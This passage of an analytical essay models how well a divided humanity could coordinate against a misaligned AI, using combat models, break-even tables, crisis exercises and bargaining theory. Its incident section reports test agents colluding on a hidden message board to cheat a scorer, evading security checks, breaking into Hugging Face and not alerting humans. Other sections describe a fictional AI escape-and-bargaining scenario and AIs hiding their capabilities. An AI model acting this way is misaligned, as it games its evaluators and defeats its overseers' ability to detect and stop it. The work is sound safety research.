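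Speed is the easiest of these to count twice. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that an AI worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 a second. By Epoch AI's figures, a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second, so the AI produces tokens about twelve times as fast. But if a task that takes a person an hour needs between 100,000 and a million tokens, the AI could take anywhere from 17 minutes to nearly 3 hours, which is between almost four times and about a third of a person's speed. A count of R in worker equivalents already includes this difference, so E should include only the extra benefit of finishing first, such as using a software flaw before anyone repairs it.

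An AI side can train a model once and use what it learned in every copy. Epoch AI points out that millions of AI workers could share what each of them learns, while people have to train every new specialist separately. The AI side would also keep its skills after losing some of its machines, as long as one copy survived. But copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a trick or security measure that stops one may stop them all.

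E compares the AI side with a united humanity that can buy the same kind of AI at the same price, so it should not include AI's price advantage over human labor. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do a task for $1 to $10 that a software engineer would charge $50 to $100 for, which implies 5 to 100 times as much work per dollar. A misaligned system has a high E only if it uses its resources in ways that humans and their own AI systems can't or won't match.

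Researchers can't determine an AI system's skill from its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The score is usually the percentage of problems solved, so it can't exceed 100 however capable the system becomes, and a rise from 40 to 80 percent doesn't mean the system achieves twice as much. The problems also have clear answers and no opponent who adapts. To calculate E from test results, researchers would need contests between an AI side and a human side with known resources, together with a value for m.

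Evidence from real work suggests that AI agents' skill in separate tasks overstates their effect on overall progress. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents were handling increasingly complex research tasks, but it expected overall progress to lag behind because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Using OpenAI's figures, the investor Tunguz showed that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. He also calculated that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing had produced only three times as many hours of work. If that relationship held generally, ten times the computing power would only about double the work done. However, the agents may have been taking on harder tasks, so the fall in output per dollar could be smaller than it looks.

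Cyberattacks raise a similar doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) found that publicly known cyber operations had largely fallen short of strategists' expectations and had mostly served tactical purposes. He expected AI to change the reasons for this, some more than others. Even if an AI were the best hacker in the world, its attacks might rarely decide a conflict.

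### Quantity against quality

Combat models are one way to quantify skill. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, examines how AI might change the balance between numbers and quality, between hiding and finding, between central and local command, and between attack and defence in cyberspace.

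ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the report's main example. One side has 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. The other has 950 cheaper drones. Lanchester's square law, which multiplies quality by numbers squared, gives these strengths:

- 300 fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- 950 drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 304 left. The nine-to-one figure must be the rate of losses when the two sides have equal numbers, because 300 fighters that each destroyed nine drones would win easily. In this battle, the drones lose about two for every fighter they destroy.

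According to ScienceBlog, the cheaper drone force wins every time. However, it has only 5.6 percent more effective strength than the fighters when quality is counted as its square root. With the decisiveness that Hwang estimated for the Second World War, the drones would win about 55 percent of such battles. Under Lanchester's linear law, they would lose, and about 194 fighters would survive. Earlier research on several campaigns found that air combat does not follow the square law, so the example is better evidence about the model than about a future war.

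The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. Three times as many P-51Ds would have matched it. RAND's analysts suggest this is probably about the largest advantage in quality any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an imagined war between the United States and China with a larger advantage, 27 to 1. About 5.2 times as many aircraft would cancel that advantage.

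#### What this means for a small, skilled side

Under the square law, a ninefold advantage in quality gives an E of only 3. An AI with one aircraft for every 99 on the human side would need each of its aircraft to be 9,801 times as lethal to be evenly matched. It could not win an open battle of attrition by skill alone, so it would have to build more weapons, capture them or keep its opponents from fighting together.

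Building a larger force may become easier. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost as much as 202 of the expensive aircraft, or about two-thirds as much as the force they defeat. An AI that controlled factories could take advantage of this, but humans could make cheap drones too, so the gap in cost raises E only if human armed forces keep buying expensive aircraft.

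A numerical advantage has limits. According to RAND's key findings, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, the most advanced weapons will still have important roles. Jensen (2026) adds in *The Art of Swarming* that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to concentrate forces, which is how the larger side benefits under the square law. He argues that drone swarms could restore the advantage of attacking if commanders have a clear plan for using them.

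RAND's findings about hiding may matter more to a small AI side than its findings about aircraft. A side with cheap decoys and false signals can confuse a searcher that has far more resources, because no amount of computing is sure to combine information from many sensors in time. This would help an AI hide copies of itself among ordinary servers, but it would also help people hide from an AI, since even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

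RAND expects AI to help cyber defenders in the long run, mainly by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it. But an attacker who compromises an AI system that defends a network may gain access to the whole network. If that system is misaligned, the AI side already has this access without having to break in.

### Ranges for R and E

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, with R measured in workers. They do not have the status of statistical confidence intervals.

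| Quantity | Range | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| R with the AI hardware of early 2026 | 50 to 5,000 | Between 1 and 100 percent of AI is misaligned |
| R if AI does as much work as people | 1 to 200 | Same |
| E from skill and speed | 0.3 to 5 | Dependence on human help at the low end, combat models at the high end |
| E including commitment | 0.3 to 50 | The AI may commit up to ten times as large a share of its resources |

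Current systems probably fall in the lower part of the range for E because they need people to supply power and repair machines, and they often need human help to finish long tasks. The upper figure for skill comes from fights between human air forces, so E could be much higher for a system far more capable than any human planner.

If the AI side controlled a tenth of today's AI, R would be 500, and with E at 1 humans would need only 0.2 percent coordination for an even chance. If AI did as much work as people and a tenth of it turned against them, R would be 19. Humans would then need 21 percent coordination for an even chance with E at 4, and with E at 20 they would be more likely to lose than to win even if perfectly coordinated.

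## Exercises and incidents: how united each side has been

The break-even calculation assumes that the AI side is united and the human side is not. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators later examined the messages the agents had sent each other, and OpenAI published an account of its response. The incident therefore provides small-scale evidence about both assumptions.

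### Who took part in the attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, and intended each to work alone. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had improvised on a shared system. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

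Of the messages METR could classify, a little over half shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. The group had some central direction but no single commander. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer.

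The agents had a strong reason to work together. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its problems are impossible to solve in the way the instructions require. Agents could pass these only by cheating, and a general way to fool the automated scorer would have helped all of them. The attack grew out of the search for one. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, but if the results are roughly right, most agents expected to gain something themselves, and their unity may have depended on that.

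The agents were also very similar. About 95 percent were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to the internal model. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so agents without this training might be less cooperative.

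### Why 700 out of 1,200 is not a measure of cohesion

Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58 percent, but the result depends on which agents we count.

| Group of agents | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched for the test | Tens of thousands | At most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board from July 8 to 13 | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

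The first figure assumes that OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents. Most of them probably never found the board, so their absence doesn't mean they would have refused to take part. The 1,200 include agents that had stopped running before the attack or arrived after it.

The difference matters because division on the AI side lowers break-even cohesion, c*. If the AI side keeps a fraction a of its potential strength, its effective effort falls from E to aE and c* falls in proportion. In Christiano's 99-to-1 case, with a 90 percent target and E = m = 1, c* is 9.1 percent against a fully cohesive AI. It would be 8.2 percent if a were 90 percent, 5.3 percent if a were 58 percent and 0.3 percent if a were 3.5 percent.

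The shares in the table do not measure a, however, because an actor can join an attack without contributing fully to it. METR, for example, counted some agents that may have taken part only briefly. In the free-riding model with quadratic costs, 700 equal and self-interested actors would all contribute something but keep only about 4 percent of their strength. Nearly universal participation is therefore compatible with a high or low a.

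To measure a, researchers would have to compare what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved under one decision-maker. METR compared the group only with a single agent, and judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached on its own. Working together therefore seems to have helped, but we don't know how far the group fell short of complete unity.

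### Sacrifices, mistakes and a shared error

METR noticed no agents free-riding by working on their own problems while they waited for others to find a general solution, although a small fraction stayed focused on their own tasks. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. One agreed to try a dangerous test and promised to report the result, but its record ends just afterwards. Other agents then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

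Many of these sacrifices were small. The agents that organized experiments looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and many volunteers already believed that the scorer would fail them. An agent with nothing to lose might take part even if it cared only about its own score. One agent gave better evidence of loyalty by agreeing to end its run early with a very large budget left, though only after others had pressed it. By contrast, the agent that first proposed one line of experiments withdrew its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high. People in laboratory contests also contributed more than purely self-interested people would, so a lack of free-riding does not by itself distinguish AI agents from humans.

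The agents were better at sharing information than at coordinating. They adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but some ignored them. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. Another complained that someone had changed its work after it told everyone not to. The agents also had trouble knowing whom to trust, even though they were copies of the same model. On July 13, one mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

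The agents' most damaging mistake was one they shared. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out the answers that the scorer would accept, and could have passed by submitting them. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, and they spent most of the next few days trying to defeat this nonexistent check. They never found a general way to do so in the period that METR studied. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. In terms of the break-even formula, the group may have been quite cohesive but much less effective than its size suggests.

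The group may also have depended on a few leaders. A large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because of some outside process, and the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by then. The attack soon wound down, but so many other agents had stopped too that we can't tell how much losing the coordinators mattered.

Tom Davidson suggested that a single defector could expose a group of colluding AIs. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that tried. One agent refused to join because the attack was malicious, but it did not report the others. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Nobody had offered the agents a reward for informing, so the incident doesn't rule out that such an offer could work.

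Because the transcripts were so long, METR based these findings mostly on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and worried it might have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### Rival AI systems

Several AI systems with different goals might compete with each other instead of acting as one. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, explores this possibility. In it, Agent-4, an American system, and Deep-1, a Chinese one, are misaligned, while Elara-3, another American system, is aligned. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, which gives it a way to reach Deep-1. The two then combine into one group with hundreds of thousands of copies.

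After both countries shut Agent-4 down, it publishes itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. The United States offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections, but more than a dozen refuse and start using Agent-4. These countries are closer to defectors than to idle countries, because they give the AI side computing power and access to weapons. Humans can tolerate much less defection than idleness.

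The two misaligned systems still estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. So they offer Elara-3 a deal in which humans keep Earth, Deep-2 (Deep-1's successor) gets half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House accepts because a war would cause enormous destruction and might end in defeat. The two systems thus get three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth, whereas the same effort would have won them a tenth in a contest for shares with m = 1.

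The scenario's author argues that such deals need credible commitments. At first, Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay loyal because neither could win alone. Later, all three systems design a new AI to enforce the agreement, and most of the world's AI chips must run it. If the misaligned systems couldn't trust each other, they would face the same problem as human allies who must divide what they win. With linear costs, two equal rivals would make only half as much joint effort, which would halve c*.

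A story can show that an outcome is conceivable, but not that it is likely. The AI Futures Project scenario follows a peaceful path largely because that was easier to model, and its writer also considered it plausible that the deal would collapse into a world war. Kokotajlo found the events a little too fast and too optimistic, though he added that similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. The Hugging Face incident is only weak evidence that rivals would join forces. Two different models used the same board, but both came from OpenAI and were working on the same kind of task. A better test would involve systems from competing companies with conflicting goals.

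### How OpenAI missed the warnings

People at OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board but decided they did not need to stop the test.

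On July 4, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of this response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Staff accidentally erased the board when they rebuilt the shared system on July 6. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the following evening agents were exchanging messages again.

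At 4:40 a.m. on July 11, one agent found a way to obtain private data from Hugging Face. By noon, hundreds of other agents had stopped what they were doing to join the attack. What one OpenAI team saw in late May had still not reached the people who needed it by July 5, at least five weeks later. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agents were already watching one board for this kind of news, while OpenAI's staff had many other things to watch. But a fast response depends on how quickly information reaches those who can act on it, and in this case it reached the agents much sooner.

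Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI was free-riding. The free-riding formula treats a company as a single actor with a coordination efficiency, c, of 100 percent, so it leaves out the loss when one part of an organization does not know what another part has seen.

Suppose that stopping an attack takes four steps: someone must notice the activity, recognize it as dangerous, report it to the right person and persuade that person to act. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, all four succeed only 41 percent of the time. Even with three independent opportunities to stop the attack, defenders would miss all three 21 percent of the time. That figure is higher if staff share the same assumptions, because they are likely to make the same mistake each time.

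Hugging Face finally shut the agents out on July 13 and asked the cloud company Modal to close another route they were using. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents still broke into more of OpenAI's own systems between July 13 and July 19. Because containment depends on the weakest member, a quick response by Hugging Face could not make up for a slow one elsewhere.

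### Crisis exercises with a rogue AI

Governments have not yet had to respond to a large attack by an escaped AI, but some officials have practised. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND began in spring 2025. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four exercises, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

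In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate or reveal what they want.

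The players' plans depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognized that they could not prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

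A wrong guess could therefore do more damage than free-riding. If the United States mobilized against China, China would probably respond, and the two would then use their strength against each other instead of against the AI. If each held a fifth of humanity's resources and committed all of it to their confrontation, c could be no higher than 60 percent, even if every other country cooperated perfectly. An AI could try to cause such a mistake by making its attacks look like the work of a government.

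Countries would still suspect each other even after everyone knew that an AI was responsible. Players in the exercises wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Forces that a country holds back to guard against its neighbours can't fight the AI. If every country held back half its strength, c would be at most 50 percent. With R = 19 and E = 4, that would be more than enough for an even chance of winning, which requires 21 percent, but not for a 90 percent chance at m = 2, which requires 63 percent.

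The players also doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. It did not know which systems were most at risk, and it would need help from the companies that built and operated them, some of which were foreign. In one exercise, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organize a response. In two exercises, they discussed what to ask of the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy potentially dangerous machines or leave them alone in case they were needed.

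Players in all four exercises thought that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before the crisis began, because it would be hard to set one up in time. They also listed measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Governments can take these measures before they agree on whom to blame, which makes them particularly useful when humanity is divided.

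The exercises do not provide a value for c. All the players sat on one government's committee, so nobody had to bargain on behalf of China or a technology company. Smith and colleagues recorded what players wanted to do, but not how much they would have spent or whether other countries would have agreed. Players also learned for certain in the second half that an AI was responsible, a question real governments might argue about for months.

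More recent exercises in Europe had similar limits. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet dealing with criminals who had exploited a fictional AI model called FlowGPT. This tests how ministers handle an AI emergency, but the adversary was human. RAND could probably learn more about coordination by having several teams play different governments with conflicting interests. It has the experience to do so, since Girven reports that his team ran 52 exercises across nine scenarios in about a year.

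### From a small incident to an open conflict

The response to the Hugging Face incident might understate the effort humans would make in a war. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue on June 27 had no reason to think anyone's survival depended on their decision. Once the companies understood what had happened, they acted more decisively. OpenAI deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it, and gave outside investigators more data when the investigators said the first set was incomplete. People who know they are in danger may also accept losses, such as shutting down valuable systems, that would seem excessive in response to an odd message on a company server.

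But an early response matters most before people know they are in danger. Until someone recognizes a threat, human effort against it is close to zero, however many resources humans have. Suppose an escaped AI starts with R at 5,000 and doubles its resources every week, while human resources stay the same. After a five-week delay, R is about 156. For a 90 percent chance of winning with E = m = 1, the coordination that humans need rises from 0.2 percent to 5.8 percent. Another five weeks would raise it to 184 percent, which even a united humanity could not reach. (The growth rate is invented for illustration, and a real AI side might grow much faster or not at all.)

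The incident may also overstate how well humans would do. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR found that they often tried to evade automated security checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. An AI planning to fight humanity would have much more reason to stay hidden. OpenAI also controlled the computers the agents ran on, so it could stop them without defeating them first.

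The companies involved also had little to gain from each other's losses. Hugging Face did not have to worry that Modal would seize its business while it dealt with the attack, or that OpenAI would later use the agents against it. States would have to consider such risks, and the states most afraid of their neighbours might be the last to shut down AI systems that their defence depended on.

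## Whether the estimates are robust

Every input to the break-even calculation is uncertain, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Natural logarithms turn the formula's multiplications into additions, which makes the inputs easier to compare:

ln c* = ln E − ln R + (1/m) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Doubling E or halving R adds 0.69 to ln c*, whatever the other values are. Decisiveness, m, affects only the last term, which is zero at even odds and grows as the target becomes stricter.

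The table uses the ranges for R and E given earlier for early-2026 AI hardware, and Hwang's two estimates of m from past battles.

| Input | Change | Added to ln c* | c* multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | From 5,000 to 50 | 4.6 | 100 |
| E | From 0.3 to 50 | 5.1 | 170 |
| m, with a 90% target | From 3.42 to 0.70 | 2.5 | 12 |
| m, with a 99% target | From 3.42 to 0.70 | 5.2 | 185 |
| Target, if m = 1 | From 90% to 99% | 2.4 | 11 |

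Suppose the errors in R, E and m are independent, and each range is equally likely to contain the true value. With a 90 percent target, E accounts for about half of the variance in ln c*, R for about two-fifths and m for the rest. With a 99 percent target, each accounts for roughly a third. Knowing m, which measures how decisive the conflict would be, therefore matters more when the target chance of survival is higher.

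The middle of these ranges gives a c* of about 5 percent for a 90 percent chance of winning, but the combined range runs from about 0.1 to 200 percent. Humans might need almost no coordination, or more than they could possibly have. If AI did as much work as people, the middle value would be about 180 percent. (These are illustrative calculations from judgements about the inputs, not published estimates.)

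The errors in R and E are probably correlated. An AI that did most of the world's work would control more resources and probably be more skilled, so a low R and a high E would tend to occur together. This makes both very low and very high values of c* more likely.

On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the range for E comes from the possibility that the AI commits ten times the share of its resources that humans do. People could narrow that gap by deciding in advance what they would give up in an emergency. They have much less influence over how skilled a misaligned AI is.

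### The break-even grid

The next table gives c* for three resource ratios, two levels of AI effectiveness and three levels of decisiveness. Bold figures are above 100 percent and so cannot be reached.

| R | E | 50%, any m | 90%, m = 1 | 90%, m = 2 | 90%, m = 4 | 99%, m = 1 | 99%, m = 2 | 99%, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | **225%** | 75% | 43% | **2,475%** | **249%** | 79% |
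| 20 | 1 | 5% | 45% | 15% | 8.7% | **495%** | 50% | 16% |
| 99 | 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 100% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 10 | **250%** | **2,250%** | **750%** | **433%** | **24,750%** | **2,487%** | **789%** |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | **450%** | **150%** | 87% | **4,950%** | **497%** | **158%** |
| 99 | 10 | 10% | 91% | 30% | 17% | **1,000%** | **101%** | 32% |

Even with full unity, humanity fails in 18 of the 42 cells. These include every cell where it has a 4-to-1 lead and the AI is ten times as effective per unit, because the AI has the greater effective strength there. With a 99-to-1 lead and equal effectiveness, a united humanity never fails, although in one of those cells any coordination loss would make it fail.

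For a 99 percent chance of winning, lowering m from 4 to 1 multiplies c* by 31, while reducing the human lead from 99 to 4 multiplies it by 25. A debate about how much of the world's resources an AI might control could therefore overlook m, which is just as important.

### How much coordination the evidence suggests

We can also calculate the lead humans would need from the coordination they might achieve. That lead, R/E, is the required superiority in effort divided by c.

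| Basis for c | c | Lead for 50% | Lead for 90%, m = 2 | Lead for 90%, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 free-riding actors, linear costs | 0.5% | 200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 200 free-riding actors, quadratic costs | 7% | 14 | 42 | 127 |
| 10 free-riding actors, quadratic costs | 32% | 3.2 | 9.5 | 28 |
| Experiments, extended to 200 actors | 20–45% | 2.2–5 | 6.7–15 | 20–45 |
| Battlefield coalitions, if they had twice their enemies' resources | 52–63% | 1.6–1.9 | 4.8–5.8 | 14–17 |

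The estimates depend heavily on the shape of the cost curve, which nobody has measured. If humanity starts with a 99-to-1 advantage in strength over the AI, it must keep 1 percent of that strength to have even odds. Two hundred free-riding actors would keep 7 percent if costs are quadratic, which is seven times what they need, but only 0.5 percent if costs are linear, which is half of what they need.

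The experimental and historical rows both depend on weak assumptions, although they look better. The experiments involved pairs of students. Extending their results to 200 actors gives 0.5 percent instead of 20 to 45 percent if pairs keep only half their strength. The battlefield coalitions had already agreed to fight together, and nobody knows whether they had twice their enemies' resources.

Putting the free-riding figures into the break-even formula is also only a heuristic, because effort in the free-riding model depends on stakes and costs, not on R. For 200 cooperating actors to exert together 99 times the AI's effort, each would have to value victory about half as much as the AI does if costs are linear, or a quarter as much if they are quadratic. With other stakes, the ratio of efforts would not match the ratio of resources.

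### What the formula leaves out

#### Surprise and secrecy

A surprise attack can lower R before humans respond. If it disables half of their resources, c* doubles, and if it disables nine-tenths, c* rises tenfold. The AI can also choose when to attack. If human coordination varied between 20 and 60 percent from year to year, a patient AI would wait for a year near 20 percent, so the average value of c would overstate human coordination at the time of the attack. The formula breaks down if the first strike decides the outcome, because resources that humans never get to use cannot affect it.

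Secrecy also makes E hard to estimate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If an AI loses little enough by hiding its ability, and highly capable AIs are not too common, all the highly capable ones hide, including those that are aligned. Tests then can't show which systems are dangerous.

#### Threats

The formula counts only the chance of winning, but an AI might also threaten to destroy what humans depend on, such as power grids or food supplies. Suppose it could ruin half of what people value even while losing. If humans had a 99 percent chance of winning, fighting would be worth only 49.5 percent of what they have now. In Christiano's case, with m = 1, a fall in coordination from 100 to 10 percent would lower that to about 45 percent. Most of the loss would come from the destruction, so better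 coordination would make little difference.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why such threats could be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI might have no civilians or territory that humans could threaten in return, and its data centres might be in human cities, where attacking them would kill many people.

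A threat is more effective against a divided group. Goldstein repeats an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because its members cannot coordinate. Goldstein concludes that people should build AIs with different designs, which might find it hard to act together. But states could also fail to coordinate. If an AI could devastate only six countries out of two hundred, each might still wait for another to attack first.

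#### Growth during delay

If the AI side grows while humans hesitate, R falls. The effect of delay is easy to calculate with the logarithmic formula, because steady growth adds the same amount to ln c* each year. With R = 500, E = 4, m = 2 and a 90 percent target, c* is 2.4 percent. If the AI side's resources tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing power did in 2025, while human resources stayed the same, c* would pass 100 percent after about three years and five months. Doubling human coordination would delay that by only seven and a half months. This is a pessimistic case, because human resources would probably grow too, since people would still control some AI systems.

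*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) gives a reason an AI might not grow this way. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specializes in power. An AI that wants paperclips would then face the same problem that people face with AI, because its more powerful helper would take all the resources and return none. The paperclip AI would therefore never switch the helper on. If Gans is right, R would fall more slowly and a large AI side would be less cohesive. But an AI that could give its copies exactly its own goals would not have this problem.

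#### Efforts that respond to the opponent

The break-even formula holds both sides' resources fixed, while in the free-riding model the AI can try harder against a divided opponent. Suppose instead that the AI made the same effort whether or not humans were united, and that a united humanity would make 99 times that effort. With linear costs, 200 actors would keep about 6 percent of their strength instead of 0.5 percent, and their chance of winning at m = 1 would be 86 percent instead of 33 percent.

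An AI that held nothing back against a united humanity would be more dangerous, but could gain less from humans being divided. A low c in the free-riding model therefore partly reflects how much the AI holds back when humans are united.

#### Victories that are not safe

To win, humans might have to rely on AI systems of their own that they had not tested properly. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country that wins a race to superintelligence avoids catastrophe with a probability equal to its level of safety, which the paper sets at 85 percent for countries that race. If that figure applied to a war against an AI, even certain victory would give humans only an 85 percent chance of a good outcome, so no amount of coordination could raise it to 90 percent. For an 80 percent chance, they would have to win 94 percent of the time, which quadruples c* at m = 1.

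### One humanity in eight models

The choice of model can matter more than any input. The table shows humanity's chance of winning in different models when it is split into 200 equal parts, with R = 99 and E = 1. The ratio models use m = 1.

One model, from Gans, is a "jungle" economy in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one and nobody can form a coalition. Each human part has about half the AI's strength, so the AI takes everything. Another model is the series of battles in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*.

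| Model | Human chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Free-riding, linear costs | 33% |
| Free-riding, linear costs, AI's effort fixed | 86% |
| Free-riding, quadratic costs | 88% |
| Difference form with k = 0.04, quadratic costs, 1 unit of AI effort | 56% |
| Series of battles | 50% |
| Lanchester's square law, AI cannot replace losses | 100% |
| Lanchester's square law, AI recovers fully after each fight | 0% |
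| Gans's jungle | 0% |

Some of these models are less plausible than others. The jungle rules out alliances by assumption, and an AI that recovers instantly from every fight is an extreme case. The ratio form also fitted Hwang's data on European battles better than the difference form did. But even without the two rows with zeros, the chances still range from 33 to 100 percent. More data on battles between human armies would not settle which model is right, because the models differ mainly in their assumptions about whether people would free-ride, whether they could fight together and how quickly an AI could rebuild.

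### Bargaining instead of fighting

Most conflicts of interest do not end in war. In the standard model that Goldstein uses, war is a lottery that destroys some of the prize, so there is always a division that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources. In Christiano's case with E = m = 1, a united humanity would win 99 percent of the time, so fighting would be worth 79 percent of the total to humans and about 1 percent to the AI. Both sides would do better with any deal that gave humans between 79 and 99 percent than by fighting.

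Division makes the terms worse for humans. At 10 percent coordination, they could expect a deal that gave them between 73 and 93 percent, and at 1 percent coordination between 40 and 60. They would pay for their division even if nobody ever fought. (Goldstein treats humanity as one party, and these figures extend his model.)

#### When a deal fails

Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. They would have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, the weapons might be new, and the two sides might analyse evidence in very different ways. People may also be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be an independent opponent.

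Humans and the AI could also disagree about how well humans would coordinate. Suppose humans believe they would achieve 50 percent coordination, while the AI expects 1 percent. With the same cost of war, humans would insist on at least 78 percent of the total and the AI on at least 40 percent. Those demands add up to more than 100 percent, so no deal is possible. This kind of war might be less likely if both sides could easily predict how united humans would be, even if the answer was "not very."

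Shifts in power are another obstacle. If the AI is getting stronger, humans cannot trust it to keep today's terms, and they may prefer to fight while they can still win. Consider two periods with one unit of resources each. A war now would decide who gets the resources in both periods and destroy a fifth of the total. If humans have a 90 percent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 1.44 units to them. If they wait, the most they can get is the whole first unit from the AI, plus whatever they can still secure later. Humans are therefore better off fighting now if waiting would reduce their chance of winning to below 55 percent.

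A divided humanity may not have this option. If its present chance of winning is below 62.5 percent, fighting now is worth less than one unit, so it would accept the first unit even if it expected to lose everything later. In Christiano's case with m = 1, its chance is that low when coordination is below about 1.7 percent. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capability, which would avoid the shift. But rival states would have to agree to the cap, and any state that broke it could restart the shift for everyone.

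#### Peace through deterrence

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* calculates when attacking would leave the AI worse off, which is the paper's condition for peace. The AI earns one unit of reward per period until humans shut it down, and the chance of shutdown is the same in every period. It can instead give up a fixed amount of reward once to take over and then run without interruption. If the AI values each period 99 percent as much as the one before and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, it attacks unless it would have to give up more than 48.75 units.

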